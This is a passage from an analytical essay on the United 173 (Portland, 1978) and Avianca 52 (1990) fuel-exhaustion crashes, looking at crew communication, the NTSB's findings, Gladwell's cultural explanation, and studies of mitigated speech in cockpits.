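McBroom had a real fault to deal with, but the crew had done what they could about it well before the fuel became critical. Mendenhall had checked the indicators on top of the wings, which showed that the main gear was down and locked. United's manual allowed the captain to land on that evidence. Maintenance staff in San Francisco then confirmed that the crew had done everything possible. The NTSB judged that the flight could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the malfunction, which means by about 17:50.

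After that, McBroom waited for the cabin crew to prepare the passengers. Under the manual, captains were supposed to tell the senior flight attendant how much time she had. McBroom set no limit and did not ask how long she needed, although he privately assumed 10 or 15 minutes. "I'm not gonna hurry the girls", he told San Francisco. This was considerate to people facing a possible gear collapse, but it left the landing time to someone who did not know how much fuel there was.

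The landing time then slipped:

- At 17:44, the captain agreed to about 18:05.
- Just after 17:57, he told Mendenhall that he would like to land in another ten minutes, or at about 18:07.
- At 18:02:44, Beebe told the controller that they intended to land in about five minutes.
- At 18:06:40, McBroom said again that they should be landing in about five minutes. The aircraft was then at least 17 nautical miles from the airport.

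Each delay was small, and nobody checked the new time against the remaining fuel. The 15 minutes that Mendenhall had warned about ended at 18:05:34. The crew spent that minute discussing the gear warning horn, the brakes and the spoilers, which are wing panels that help slow an aircraft after landing.

Mendenhall's trip to the cabin also took him away from the fuel panel for about four minutes. The NTSB originally reported that the first officer had made this trip. It issued a correction, but AVweb's *Close-Up*, which reprints the report, still contains the error. The mistake matters because the engineer was the person most likely to notice the gauges falling. Apparently, nobody had told either pilot to watch the fuel while he was away, or at any other time during the delay.

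At 18:01:12, the aircraft was about five nautical miles from the airport when the controller asked for a turn that would take it away. Beebe accepted the turn and McBroom did not object. The NTSB held that an accident became inevitable at this point. That seems too strong, because by the clock the aircraft had nearly 12 minutes of fuel left and the runway was close. A prompt turn back might still have saved the aircraft, but none of the three suggested one.

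Mendenhall's next remark, "about three on the fuel and that's it", came 70 seconds later, with the airport still about five nautical miles away. It was probably the last warning that could have prevented the crash. "And that's it" hints at alarm, or at least finality, but Mendenhall again gave a quantity and left the captain to work out what it meant. McBroom said "Okay" and told him to switch off the fuel pumps if the gear folded on touchdown. He seems to have taken the remark as a reminder of the fire risk.

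When Beebe announced the first engine failure, McBroom asked "Why?" twice, and Beebe had to tell him, "Fuel." Each engine normally drew from its own tanks, so one could stop while the others still ran. At 18:07:12, McBroom made his first request for an approach since the gear problem began. Even then, with three engines running and the total fuel gauge showing 1,000 lb, he had Mendenhall reset a circuit breaker to see whether the gear lights would come on.

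The NTSB considered whether McBroom had been burning off fuel on purpose to reduce the risk of fire. It found no evidence of this and thought he would have told his crew if he had been. It concluded that the gear problem had a "disorganizing effect" on him and that the crew's attention to their instruments had probably narrowed.

### Whether the crew knew

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel properly and to respond properly to the low fuel and to what his crew told him about it. It named as a contributing cause the failure of the other two flight crew members "either to fully comprehend the criticality of the fuel state" or to communicate their concern successfully. The agency did not choose between these failures, though they are very different, since someone who has not grasped the danger has no concern to communicate.

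The NTSB reasoned, in part, that the crew did not know the fuel state. It believed that if they had known, someone would have mentioned the time to fuel exhaustion, and nobody did until recovery was impossible. But if rank kept the crew quiet, they could have known and said nothing, so their silence does not establish whether they knew.

Mendenhall's words after the engines began to fail are better evidence. "Five thousand in there", he told the captain, "but we lost it." At about 18:11, he exclaimed at how suddenly the fuel had gone and added, "I told you we had four." He would not have been so surprised if he had been counting down to fuel exhaustion. His last report of 4,000 lb was 14 minutes earlier, long enough to burn about 3,100 lb at 220 lb a minute. He also seems to have thought that he had kept the captain informed, which was true of the amount in pounds.

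Beebe is harder to judge. He asked about the fuel three times in ten minutes, queried the captain's figure of 15 minutes, and knew at once why the engine was failing. He could have been worried and preferred questions to objections, or he could have been monitoring the flight as a first officer should. The NTSB called his comments "subtle" and said he first expressed a direct view at 18:08:45, when he said to get the aircraft on the ground. It quoted the captain's interviews on several points but gave no account from Beebe, who survived, of what he had understood.

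According to a panel on crew training in AVweb's reprint, the first officer knew the aircraft was low on fuel and failed to express his concerns convincingly. He did know the quantity, but the NTSB had left open whether he knew what it meant. The panel also leaves out Mendenhall, whose warning was clearer than anything Beebe said before the engines failed.

The transcript shows little sign that either man was afraid of McBroom. Beebe called him "buddy" when asking about the fuel and again when announcing the engine failure. McBroom didn't rebuke anyone for bringing up fuel. The FAA suggests that his far greater experience may have made the others more likely to rely on his decisions and less likely to question them openly. Such trust is possible on a friendly flight deck, and it would have made them less inclined to check his arithmetic. The NTSB made a similar general point, writing that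 a captain's stature may put "subtle pressure" on a crew to conform.

The NTSB's fifteenth finding goes further than its statement of probable cause, saying that neither man conveyed any concern about fuel exhaustion until the accident was inevitable. Mendenhall had certainly conveyed concern at 17:50, but he said that they would be low, not that they would run out, so the finding is defensible only on a strict reading of "exhaustion". United's manual already required crew members to tell the captain at once about a departure from safe practice, so that he "is aware of and understands" the situation. By that standard, reporting a fuel figure was not enough if the captain had missed its meaning.

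Some pilots blame the gauges instead, according to AOPA. United had fitted new ones seven months before the crash. The old gauges showed pounds directly, but crews had to multiply the new tank readings by 100 and the new total by 1,000. McBroom probably confused the two multipliers after the first engine failed, when he described a tank gauge as falling from 1,000 lb straight to zero. The NTSB found no sign of such a mistake earlier. The table supports that finding. Misreading a tank gauge this way would have made the fuel appear ten times greater, but the figures the crew settled on before the first engine failed were all within about 900 lb of the calculated amount. However, the investigators could test only three of the eight tank gauges, and the total gauge was too badly damaged to test.

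Whipple (2015), in *Crash Course*, a thesis on the accident, objects that the usual account blames the pilot and ignores United's role. Corrosion in the landing gear started the emergency, and United had not yet modified the part that failed. This belongs on the list of causes, but it does not explain why the crew stayed in the air until the fuel ran out.

### Recommendation A-79-47

In *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-47* (1979), the NTSB asked the FAA to have its inspectors urge airlines to teach crews to manage all the people and other resources available on the flight deck. The training was to stress "participative management for captains and assertiveness training for other cockpit crewmembers", so that captains would draw on their crews and crew members would speak up.

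The letter connects Portland with five earlier accidents, including the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet in Florida, whose crew let the plane descend while they dealt with a landing gear light. According to the NTSB, in each case either the whole crew fixed on one problem and stopped monitoring the flight, or the captain did not adequately receive what the others tried to tell him. The agency did not sort the five accidents into these groups, and Portland has features of both. Assertiveness training addresses the second kind of failure better than the first. At Portland, it might have led Mendenhall to repeat himself or demand a landing, but he would still have needed to work out how much time was left.

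The FAA quickly complied with a bulletin to its inspectors in November 1979, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as satisfied the following March, according to the FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*. The bulletin asked inspectors to encourage the training but did not make it compulsory. United introduced its own programme in 1981. Werfelman (2011), in *Assert Yourself*, reports that after a 2009 crash in which a first officer had not pressed the captain about continuing an approach, the NTSB wanted assertiveness training for first officers added to existing courses.

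The FAA also rejected A-81-14, which it lists among the recommendations from the Portland crash. In it, the NTSB asked for every airline's flight manual to state the amount of fuel below which a crew should not delay landing. An engineer could then have told his captain that they had reached the limit, without calculating it himself or judging how alarmed to sound. The FAA replied that existing rules on fuel planning were adequate. In April 1982, the NTSB closed the file and marked the response "unacceptable".

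## Avianca 52, 1990: a fuel emergency reported without the word "emergency"

On the evening of 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed on a wooded hillside on Long Island, New York. Of the 158 people on board, 73 died, including the captain, first officer and flight engineer. At Portland, nobody had worked out how many minutes the fuel would last, but the Avianca captain realised that he had an emergency and twice ordered his first officer to say so. The first officer told controllers four times that the aircraft was running out of fuel and asked twice for "priority", but never used the word "emergency".

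### Three holding patterns and a missed approach

Flight 052 left Medellín at 15:08 with about 80,500 lb of fuel, according to NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991). The plan called for 72,430 lb, enough for the trip of 4 hours 40 minutes, a flight on to an alternate airport and some reserve. Bad weather had slowed arrivals at New York's Kennedy airport, so controllers put the flight in three holding patterns for a total of 1 hour 17 minutes: 19 minutes over Norfolk, Virginia, 29 minutes near Atlantic City, and 29 minutes at CAMRN, a point 39 nautical miles south of Kennedy.

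The engineer logged 17,000 lb of fuel at 19:42, when the crew began to descend. The engines started to fail just before 21:33, which gives a rough rate of use:

17,000 lb ÷ 111 minutes = about 153 lb per minute

This is very close to the NTSB's figures for a 707 in a holding pattern. By this estimate, the crew had about 7,200 lb left, enough for 47 minutes of flying, when they told a controller that they could no longer reach Boston, their alternate. In February 1980, Boeing had suggested that airlines treat 7,000 lb as the minimum gauge reading for a 707 on landing. The Avianca crew were down to about that amount before they left their last holding pattern.

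The captain followed a radio beam, the glide slope, down towards the runway. The headwind dropped from about 60 knots at 1,000 feet to 20 knots at the surface, and he let the aircraft sink well below the beam. An alarm sounded "pull up" 11 times in 15 seconds. At 200 feet, still 1.3 miles from the runway, he asked where it was, and the first officer could not see it either. The captain abandoned the approach at 21:23:28. Controllers were guiding the aircraft round for a second attempt when the engines stopped.

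### What the first officer told the controllers

The first officer handled the radio in English and repeated the instructions to the captain in Spanish. The table lists his messages about fuel or urgency. "Center" is the unit that handled the aircraft on its way to New York, "approach" the one that lined it up for landing, and "tower" the one at the airport.

| Time | To | First officer's message | Reply |
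|---|---|---|---|
| 20:44:50 | Center | "I think we need priority", on hearing that the hold might last until 21:05 | How long can you hold, and what is your alternate? |
| 20:46:03 | Center | "we'll be able to hold about five minutes that's all we can do" | What is your alternate? |
| 20:46:13 | Center | Boston, but it is "full of traffic I think" | Say again your alternate |
| 20:46:24 | Center | It was Boston, but "we can't do it now" and "we run out of fuel now" | Clearance to Kennedy |
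| 21:24:08 | Tower | "we'll try once again we're running out of fuel" | "Okay" |
| 21:25:10 | Approach | "we're running out of fuel sir" | "Okay", and a new heading |
| 21:26:43 | Approach | "I guess so thank you very much", when asked whether a route 15 miles to the northeast is fine "with you and your fuel" | The controller keeps to that route |
| 21:29:11 | Approach | "can you give us a final now", meaning a turn towards the runway | "Affirmative", and a left turn |
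| 21:30:36 | Approach | "negative sir we just running out of fuel", when told to climb to 3,000 feet | "Okay", and another left turn |
| 21:32:49 | Approach | "we just ah lost two engines and ah we need priority please" | A turn towards the approach path, with 15 miles to go to its outer marker |

Most of these messages are not especially soft. "I think we need priority" is close to a crew obligation statement, one of the more direct of Fischer and Orasanu's six forms. "We're running out of fuel" is not softened, but it counts as a hint on their list because it proposes no action.

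The statement about five minutes was unclear in a different way, because the first officer did not say what would happen after that. Both controllers at the center thought he meant that the plane could hold for five minutes and would then have to leave for Kennedy or Boston, although it could no longer reach Boston.

"I guess so thank you very much" is the softest message, and probably the most damaging. The controller had asked whether the plane had enough fuel for a longer route, and the first officer accepted it. He may have been polite because the controller was busy, but he may also have been guessing. The gauge for total fuel probably still showed about 2,700 lb when the electrical power failed, although the tanks were practically empty. If it was wrong by the same amount six minutes earlier, when he answered, it would have shown more than 3,000 lb, enough for about 20 minutes. But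 the gauges for two of the tanks were more accurate, and the captain had just said that the plane had no fuel. The first officer therefore had good reason to answer "no", or at least "I don't know".

### What the controllers passed on

Two controllers at the center were handling the flight. One talked to the crew while the other listened in and telephoned the approach unit. The second controller called the unit at 20:46:24, the same second the first officer began to explain that the plane could no longer reach Boston. The controller later told investigators that he had missed part of that message.

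He told the approach unit that Avianca could "only do 5 more minutes in the hold" and asked whether it could take the flight or he should set it up for its alternate. He had heard the crew's request for priority but did not mention it. His colleague had heard everything but did not check what had been passed on. The approach controller therefore knew nothing of a fuel problem, and the offer of an alternate implied that the flight could still reach another airport. He asked about the aircraft's speed and accepted the flight.

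When the first officer called the approach unit at 20:47:21, he gave his height and the code letter of the weather broadcast he had heard, but did not mention fuel. Seven minutes later the controller told him he would have to "spin" the plane, which meant flying a full circle to make room for other traffic, and the first officer accepted. In all, he went almost 38 minutes without mentioning fuel on the radio.

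The cockpit voice recording, which covers the last 40 minutes, suggests why. At 21:09, the flight engineer said that the controllers already knew "we are in bad condition". According to the transcript, the first officer added that they were giving the flight priority, though the NTSB's narrative attributes this remark to the engineer. A couple of minutes earlier, the first officer had joked that they would have hamburgers that night. He seems to have believed that he had warned the controllers and that they had understood, and he does not sound too timid to give a warning.

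After the missed approach, the tower controller answered "okay" to the first officer's report about fuel and sent the flight back to the approach unit without passing it on. This time the first officer repeated it himself. The approach controller evidently heard him, since he asked about the fuel a minute and a half later, but the controllers in his unit still did not understand the danger. Just after 21:33, when two engines had stopped, someone in the approach unit told the tower that Avianca had "lost an engine and we're trying to find out why".

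### What the captain ordered

The captain depended on the first officer to talk to the controllers and tell him what they said. This arrangement failed after the missed approach. The captain's words below are the NTSB's translations from Spanish.

| Captain | What the first officer sent | What he told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| 21:24:06: "tell them we are in emergency" | That they would try again and were running out of fuel | That he had said they would try again, because "now we can't" |
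| 21:24:22: "advise him we are emergency", then "did you tell him" | Nothing new | "Yes sir", "I already advised him" |
| 21:25:08: "advise him we don't have fuel" | "we're running out of fuel sir" | When asked 20 seconds later, that he had already told him |
| 21:26:46: "what did he say" | He had just sent "I guess so thank you very much" | That the controller wanted 15 miles to bring them back to the approach path |

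The second exchange did the most harm. The captain asked whether the controller knew about the emergency, and the first officer said yes. But he had told the controller only that the aircraft was running out of fuel, and the controller had treated those words as routine. The captain then had no reason to declare an emergency himself, though he could easily have done so, since the Spanish "emergencia" is nearly the same word.

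The NTSB thought the captain may have been too busy flying to notice, but considered it more likely that his limited English kept him from following the radio. Earlier in the descent, however, he had sometimes responded to controllers without waiting for a translation. During the final approach, he asked nine times for someone to repeat an instruction or confirm the aircraft's settings, and he told the first officer to speak louder. He may have been losing track of the conversation in both English and Spanish.

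The first officer's omission of the word is harder to explain. He may have thought that "running out of fuel" meant the same thing. He was also extremely busy. At 21:24:04 the tower controller asked whether the aircraft was turning left. The captain gave his order two seconds later, and two seconds after that the first officer tried to satisfy both men in one transmission. A minute later he correctly repeated a heading of 080 to the controller, then told the captain several times that it was 180. He may also have mistakenly believed that he had declared an emergency.

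Deference to the captain does not explain the omission, because the captain needed no persuading and had ordered the first officer to say "emergency". The NTSB thought the accident might already have been inevitable by then, less than nine minutes before the first engine failed. It considered the two key factors to be the earlier failure to report the fuel situation properly from the holding pattern at CAMRN and the breakdown in communication.

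### "Priority", "minimum fuel" and "emergency"

American rules attached different duties to words that could sound much alike to a pilot. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a letter sent less than a month after the crash, reproduced the official guidance:

- "Minimum fuel" meant that a crew could not accept any undue delay on reaching the destination. It was not an emergency and gave no right to go first, but a controller who heard it had to tell the next unit and watch for delays.
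- An "emergency" could be "distress", which meant serious or imminent danger, or "urgency", which meant concern about safety that called for timely help. The signals for these were "mayday" and "pan-pan".
- A crew who needed to go first in order to land safely were supposed to declare an emergency and report the remaining fuel in minutes.

"Minimum fuel" sounds calmer than "we run out of fuel now", but it might have been more effective, because a controller at the center who heard it would have had to pass it to the approach unit. The controller had no such duty to pass on the first officer's own words.

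Under the guidance, a pilot was also in at least an urgency condition as soon as he became doubtful about fuel endurance. The letter quotes an instruction to ask for help at that point, before the situation turned into distress, so the first officer did not have to be certain that the engines would stop. Controllers were likewise told to handle a situation as an emergency if they were "in doubt" whether it was one.

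"Priority" was a much weaker term. The controllers' handbook defined it as "precedence, established by order of urgency or importance", but the word did not oblige them to do anything in particular. The controllers told investigators that they would do their utmost for a pilot who asked for priority but would respond immediately to "mayday", "pan-pan" or "emergency". They seem to have sensed some urgency, because they cleared Flight 052 out of the hold within two minutes of the request. After that, they believed they had given the crew what it wanted.

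The first officer had probably learned to say "priority" in training. In 1980 bulletins, Boeing told airlines that crews with very low fuel should request "priority handling". An Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had trained at Boeing and come away with the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. Cushman's *New Disclosure in Inquiry On Avianca Plane Crash* (1990), a New York Times report on the hearings, quotes Captain Saul Pertuz of Avianca saying his instructions were "just to convey an idea", without specific words. The airline also wrote to the investigators that asking for priority was "a valid procedure for low-fuel conditions".

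Avianca had an interest in saying so. Cushman observes that the airline and the controllers were each trying to blame the other. But Boeing had published its wording ten years before the crash, so Avianca did not invent the explanation afterwards. The explanation also accounts for the first officer's last request. With two engines out, he again said "we need priority please", which reads more like the phrase he had learned than an attempt to be tactful. Training does not explain why he twice failed to pass on the captain's word "emergency", first about 40 seconds after the captain abandoned the approach and again shortly afterwards.

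The extract from Avianca's manual printed in the NTSB report includes the American advice that "minimum fuel" did not imply a need for priority. It leaves out the next point, about declaring an emergency and giving the remaining fuel in minutes. A pilot who read only that extract would not learn what to say if he needed priority.

### Language, fatigue and the delays

Language does not fully explain the communication failure. The NTSB blamed much of it on the crew's limited English and poor knowledge of standard terms, but also found that the first officer spoke English well enough for controllers to understand him. Both can be true if he could speak the language but did not know which words would make controllers act. A native speaker with the same training might also have asked for priority. The NTSB had looked at other "minimum fuel" incidents and found confusion over critical words at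 both American and foreign airlines.

Fatigue probably affected the landing more than the crew's choice of words did. The aircraft had a history of autopilot trouble. The NTSB suspected that the captain had flown it by hand all the way from Medellín, but could not confirm this because the flight data recorder was not working. It concluded that a tired and worried captain, with no automatic guidance, had flown the approach badly in difficult winds. If he had landed, few people outside the cockpit would have known how little fuel was left.

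The crew also had poor information and did not ask for more. Their weather reports were nine to ten hours old at departure. Avianca's computer listed Boston as the alternate on every flight to Kennedy, regardless of the forecast, and the weather in Boston was below the legal minimum that night. A contract dispatcher in Miami had gathered the latest weather and traffic news in case the crew called as they flew past, but they never did. Meanwhile, Pan American crews waiting to land at Kennedy were agreeing with their dispatchers on an exact time to divert. With such a deadline, the Avianca crew would have had a reason to divert before their fuel ran low, and would not have needed to persuade a controller of anything.

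The Federal Aviation Administration had let too many aircraft head for Kennedy. Its traffic managers in Washington planned for 33 arrivals an hour. The local specialist had thought about 28 was right, and the published standard for the runway in use was 23 in such weather. Bad visibility then closed a second runway to arrivals more than four hours earlier than planned. Some flights waited 95 minutes in a single holding pattern. Overcrowding explains why Flight 052 was short of fuel and why the controllers were too busy to ask many questions, but other crews in the same queue diverted or landed.

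*Anatomy of a system accident* (Helmreich, 1994) analysed the crash using two models that take all of this into account. One is a model of crew performance that Helmreich had developed with Clay Foushee. The other is the psychologist James Reason's idea of "latent pathogens", weaknesses that lie unnoticed in an organisation until they combine with events on a particular day. Boston's automatic place on the flight plan is a good example, because it did no harm on evenings when Kennedy was open and nobody needed an alternate.

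### Who was at fault

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to manage their fuel adequately and to tell controllers about the emergency before the fuel ran out. It listed the contributing factors as the crew's failure to use a dispatcher, the FAA's poor management of traffic, and the lack of standard, understandable terms for minimum and emergency fuel. Wind, fatigue and stress also contributed by causing the first approach to fail.

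The agency was lenient toward the controllers. It judged their actions proper given what the crew had told them, and it thought the two men at the center had made reasonable assumptions. But it also said that further questions might have cleared up the confusion, and it was concerned that the controllers had attached no significance to "priority". The leniency is harder to accept because controllers were instructed to treat doubtful cases as emergencies, and a controller who hears that a crew cannot reach their alternate airport and are running out of fuel surely has grounds for doubt.

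Two of the five board members wrote separate statements. Jim Burnett supported the probable cause but voted against the report because he thought it was too lenient on the controllers. He listed four lapses, including the tower's failure to pass on the remark about fuel, though he accepted that they had not caused the crash. Christopher Hart, by contrast, disputed the claim that standard terms were lacking, since "mayday" and "emergency" already existed and the pilots had not used them.

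Hart was right that a suitable word existed, and the captain had chosen it. But the majority had a point about the stage before an emergency, when a crew can still land safely if nobody delays them, because Boeing, Avianca and the FAA used "priority" for it in different ways. The NTSB asked the FAA to work with the International Civil Aviation Organization on a shared glossary of fuel terms. It suggested, for example, that "emergency low fuel" could mean that 20 minutes of fuel remained. It also revived the proposal for stated minimum fuel levels that the FAA had rejected after Portland, and added a level at which a crew should ask for emergency handling.

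Colombia's civil aviation authority wanted the probable cause to include how controllers handled the flight. It argued that the approach unit should have refused an aircraft it had no room for, because this would have forced the crew to face their situation. It also described the "spin" as an unannounced holding pattern, imposed on a crew who had already said they were running out of fuel. Its account helps explain why the crew felt reassured when the center cleared them to Kennedy. However, a refusal at 20:46 would have left them with 47 minutes of fuel and no suitable airport arranged.

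### The argument from national culture

None of the NTSB's 24 findings mentions deference or national culture. Gladwell made both central to his account in the *Outliers* chapter "The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes". He relied on the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who had compared the attitudes of IBM employees in many countries and ranked the countries by power distance. Colombia scored high and the United States fairly low.

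Gladwell argues that the first officer saw himself as subordinate to both his captain and the controllers. He waited for the captain to take charge, and he hinted to the controllers, as a Colombian would to a superior, expecting them to understand. The New York controllers, who were famously brusque, were used to people who said what they wanted, so when he mentioned fuel at the end of a routine reply, they assumed that he had no serious problem. On this view, the message failed because the two sides had different expectations about who must make the meaning clear, not because either was careless.

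Some details fit this account. The first officer said "sir" and "thank you very much" while the fuel ran out, and he mentioned fuel after reading back the heading or altitude. He was 28 and had 64 hours in the 707, while the captain was 51 and had nearly 1,500 hours more in it. Gladwell also cites Helmreich, who had suggested more cautiously that Colombians' high power distance could have left the junior men waiting for decisions that the captain did not make.

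The transcript fits this argument poorly at the most important point, because a first officer who deferred strongly to his captain should have repeated the captain's word "emergency", and he did not. He also answered "negative" when a controller told him to climb, and he had already asked for priority unprompted. This makes it harder for Gladwell to reply that he was caught between two authorities and gave way to the controllers. Besides, a controller is not a pilot's superior, and would have been obliged to help if he had declared an emergency.

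The Portland crash also weakens Gladwell's argument. United 173's crew came from a country with fairly low power distance, yet they too talked about fuel until the engines stopped. If Americans and Colombians can both fail this way, nationality cannot be the whole explanation. A national average is also weak evidence about one man. Nobody measured this first officer's attitude to authority, so Gladwell infers it from his nationality and then uses it to explain his words. Boeing's bulletin explains the choice of "priority" without that inference.

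Gladwell extends the argument to Korean Air, which by his figures lost aircraft at about 17 times United's rate between 1988 and 1998. His main example is Flight 801, which hit a hill on the approach to Guam in August 1997, killing 228 people. The flight engineer had remarked that the weather radar had been very useful, which Gladwell reads as a hint that the captain should not count on seeing the runway. He credits much of the airline's recovery to David Greenberg, an executive from Delta Air Lines, who made English the working language of its pilots. In Gladwell's view, English freed the pilots from the many levels of politeness in Korean, and so from the hierarchy that went with them.

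A 2013 post on the blog *Ask a Korean!* accused Gladwell of quoting selectively from the Guam transcript and pointed out that the crew were already using a good deal of English. The official investigation partly supports Gladwell, since it blamed the first officer and engineer for not monitoring the captain effectively. But it also blamed the captain's handling of the approach, his fatigue, the airline's training, and the FAA's decision to restrict a system at Guam that should have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low. A few seconds before impact, the first officer called in plain words for the captain to abandon the approach. An earlier call might have saved the aircraft, but nobody can tell whether he had held back out of respect or had only just understood the danger.

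Korean Air's recovery does not prove that culture had been the problem either, though Gladwell treats it as proof. Greenberg brought in a Boeing subsidiary to take over pilot training at about the same time as he changed the language, so either measure could have made the airline safer. The recovery is equally good evidence that Korean pilots, with the same nationality and upbringing as before, could fly safely once their airline trained them better.

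## Whether softer wording makes warnings fail: studies of recordings and pilots

A single transcript cannot show whether a blunter warning would have worked, because each flight happened only once. Goguen and colleagues instead compared many remarks from eight accident transcripts and found that the soft ones failed more often. Their data cannot show that the softness caused the failures, since people also speak softly when they are unsure. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, removed much of that uncertainty by giving airline pilots written incidents in which the problem was plain, and found that first officers still mostly hinted.

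### Eight accidents, 1,725 remarks

The eight crashes, including United 173, took place between 1972 and 1982. Goguen and colleagues chose transcripts in which the crew's coordination visibly broke down and everyone spoke English, which ruled out the KLM crew at Tenerife. They divided the talk into 1,725 speech acts and coded each one for twelve features, including who spoke, whether the topic was new and how softly the speaker put it, which they rated on their four-level scale.

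The tests covered only remarks between crew members about the flight, and left out checklists, which crews recite in fixed, direct wording. The researchers drew their hypotheses from the transcripts of two crashes, Portland and a 1973 Texas International crash in Arkansas. They tested each hypothesis on the other six transcripts before pooling all eight.

They measured failure in two ways:

- Topic failure occurs when someone raises a new topic and no other speaker takes it up. If a first officer mentions ice on the wings and the captain replies about the queue for take-off, the topic has failed. If the captain says "Yes, there's a lot of it", the topic has succeeded, even if he does nothing about the ice.
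- A draft order fails when the captain does not ratify it, either aloud or by acting on it.

These measures can show whether captains took up a subject or accepted a proposal, but not whether they understood the danger. They therefore miss how the best-known warnings at Tenerife and Portland failed. At Tenerife, the KLM engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear, and his captain answered, so the topic succeeded. The engineer's topic also succeeded at Portland, where Captain McBroom said "Okay" to the last fuel figure. Neither engineer proposed an action, so their remarks were probably not draft orders. The KLM first officer's "Wait a minute" was a draft order, and his captain ratified it by waiting.

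### Small differences, mostly in the expected direction

The table gives the main results for all eight transcripts. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if there were no true difference. The last column gives a rough estimate of each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

| Softer group | Compared with | Remarks | p | Estimated difference |
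|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to superiors | Requests to subordinates | 254 | 0.022 | 0.25 |
| Requests outside a recognised emergency | Requests during one | 278 | 0.0003 | 0.4 |
| Requests outside a recognised problem | Requests during one | 278 | 0.047 | 0.2 |
| New topics that failed | New topics that succeeded | 266 | 0.0064 | 0.3 |
| Draft orders the captain did not ratify | Draft orders he ratified | 62 | 0.008 | 0.6 |

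The estimates come from the published t-values. A t-value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. If the two groups are equal in size, then:

difference in standard deviations ≈ 2t ÷ √(number of remarks)

For draft orders, this is 2 × 2.41 ÷ √62, or about 0.6. Unequal groups would make the true figure somewhat larger.

Rank made less difference than the accident literature might suggest. The difference for requests was 0.25 standard deviations, which is only about an eighth of a step on the four-level scale, since one standard deviation was about half a step. Captains and subordinates must often have spoken at the same level. In the two transcripts that had suggested the hypothesis, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.32), which fits the relaxed tone at Portland. The result for draft orders is stronger, but it comes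 mainly from 47 proposals in the six test transcripts, and the 15 in the other two showed no clear difference.

The evidence on failed topics is weaker than it looks. For the six test transcripts, Goguen and colleagues report t = 1.65 and p = 0.01. With 184 remarks, a t-value of 1.65 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, so one of the figures must be wrong. The t-value fits the pooled result better. If the t-value is correct, the new transcripts gave only borderline support, and much of the pooled result comes from the two transcripts that the idea was based on.

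The finding about emergencies has the strongest statistical support, but it covers only recognised emergencies, which begin when the whole crew, including the captain, first attends to the situation that led to the accident. It is therefore weak evidence about how a first officer speaks after noticing a danger that the captain has not. It shows that crew members can stop softening their words when they all see the danger. Goguen and colleagues found this encouraging, because training in directness would build on something crews already do.

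They also looked at planning and explanation, which matter because a fuel reading is more useful when someone explains what it means for the landing. Captains and subordinates each produced about half of the talk, but captains produced 62 per cent of the planning and explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Crews planned and explained more after recognising a problem, but less after recognising an emergency. A crew that uses the problem stage badly, as at Portland, may therefore do little to make up for it in the emergency.

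### Why soft remarks might fail for other reasons

The most obvious alternative explanation is that first officers use softer wording when they have a weaker case. A first officer who is certain that the aircraft is heading for a storm might say "Turn left". If she only half suspects that it is a little off course, she might say "Should we maybe be further left?", and the captain might check, see that the course is fine and carry on. Enough pairs like this would produce the result for draft orders even if wording had no effect on captains.

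The study cannot rule this out, because none of the twelve coded features records whether a proposal was right or how sure the speaker was. Goguen and colleagues say that the result draws attention to cases in which a captain ignores a correct suggestion. Such cases certainly exist, but the statistics do not separate correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

Rank could also explain part of the result for topics. Subordinates speak more softly than captains, and a crew may be quicker to answer a captain because of his rank. The test put all speakers together, so soft topics could appear to fail because of their wording when they failed because subordinates raised them. The test of draft orders avoids this problem because none of those came from the captain. But it may have a similar problem with urgency. Once everyone recognises an emergency, subordinates speak more directly and captains probably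 have more reason to accept a good proposal.

The statistics also treat each remark as a separate piece of evidence, although all 1,725 came from 25 people in eight crews. If a soft-spoken engineer raises one matter four times with a preoccupied captain, the study may count four failures that all stem from one bad working relationship. Goguen and colleagues reply that a remark usually affects only the next few, but they acknowledge that nobody had formally tested this for speech acts. They did check that the most talkative person of each rank was not unusually soft or blunt. That rules out one source of distortion, but particular pairs of people could still have skewed the results.

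All eight flights also ended in accidents. The researchers argue that choosing flights with a breakdown in coordination could not affect how softly people spoke. But it could affect how often soft remarks failed, because a mild warning that has no effect is one kind of breakdown. Flights on which a captain heard a hint, corrected his course and landed normally could not have been in the sample.

One of the eight shows how hard it is to separate softness from doubt. In January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington with ice on it and crashed into the Potomac River. A frozen sensor gave the crew a false reading of engine power. According to the transcript in Fischer's report, the first officer had remarked on icicles and said de-icing gave "a false feeling of security". He then suggested checking for ice again: "Let's check those tops again since we've been sitting here awhile".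 The captain replied that he thought they would be leaving in a minute.

The remarks about icicles were hints. The request for another check was more direct, since it named an action and gave a reason, but the captain did not act on it. During the take-off run, the first officer asked whether a reading seemed right and then said, "Ah, that's not right". The captain disagreed. The first officer contradicted him again, then said "maybe it is", and finally said he didn't know.

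In a paper included in Fischer's report, Fischer and Orasanu suggest that indirect speech is one possible reason these warnings failed. This is plausible for the remarks about ice. During the take-off run, however, the first officer asked a question, then flatly disagreed, and only then expressed doubt. By the end, he seems to have been unsure which reading to believe. Speaking more bluntly might have helped him less than a rule requiring crews to stop the take-off if two people disagree about engine power.

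Goguen and colleagues say that accident transcripts cannot show whether training in directness would improve how crews perform. They propose training some crews and comparing their flying with that of others in a simulator. They were already analysing 16 simulated flights and expected some of them to be successful. Fischer and Orasanu report that research on simulated flights also found first officers less direct than captains, so the difference between ranks is not limited to accidents. Fischer also mentions a later analysis by Linde, in which captains were less likely to act on indirect suggestions, but it reused the eight accident transcripts and so is not fully independent support.

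### What pilots write when the problem is clear

Fischer and Orasanu recruited 157 male pilots, 69 captains and 88 first officers, from three major U.S. airlines. Each read eight short incidents in which the other pilot was flying and had made a mistake, then wrote down exactly what he would say. Captains and first officers read about the same mistakes, but each corrected a pilot of the other rank. In one incident, the aircraft is heading for heavy rain 25 miles away, in an area with reported thunderstorms, and the stated aim is to avoid that area.

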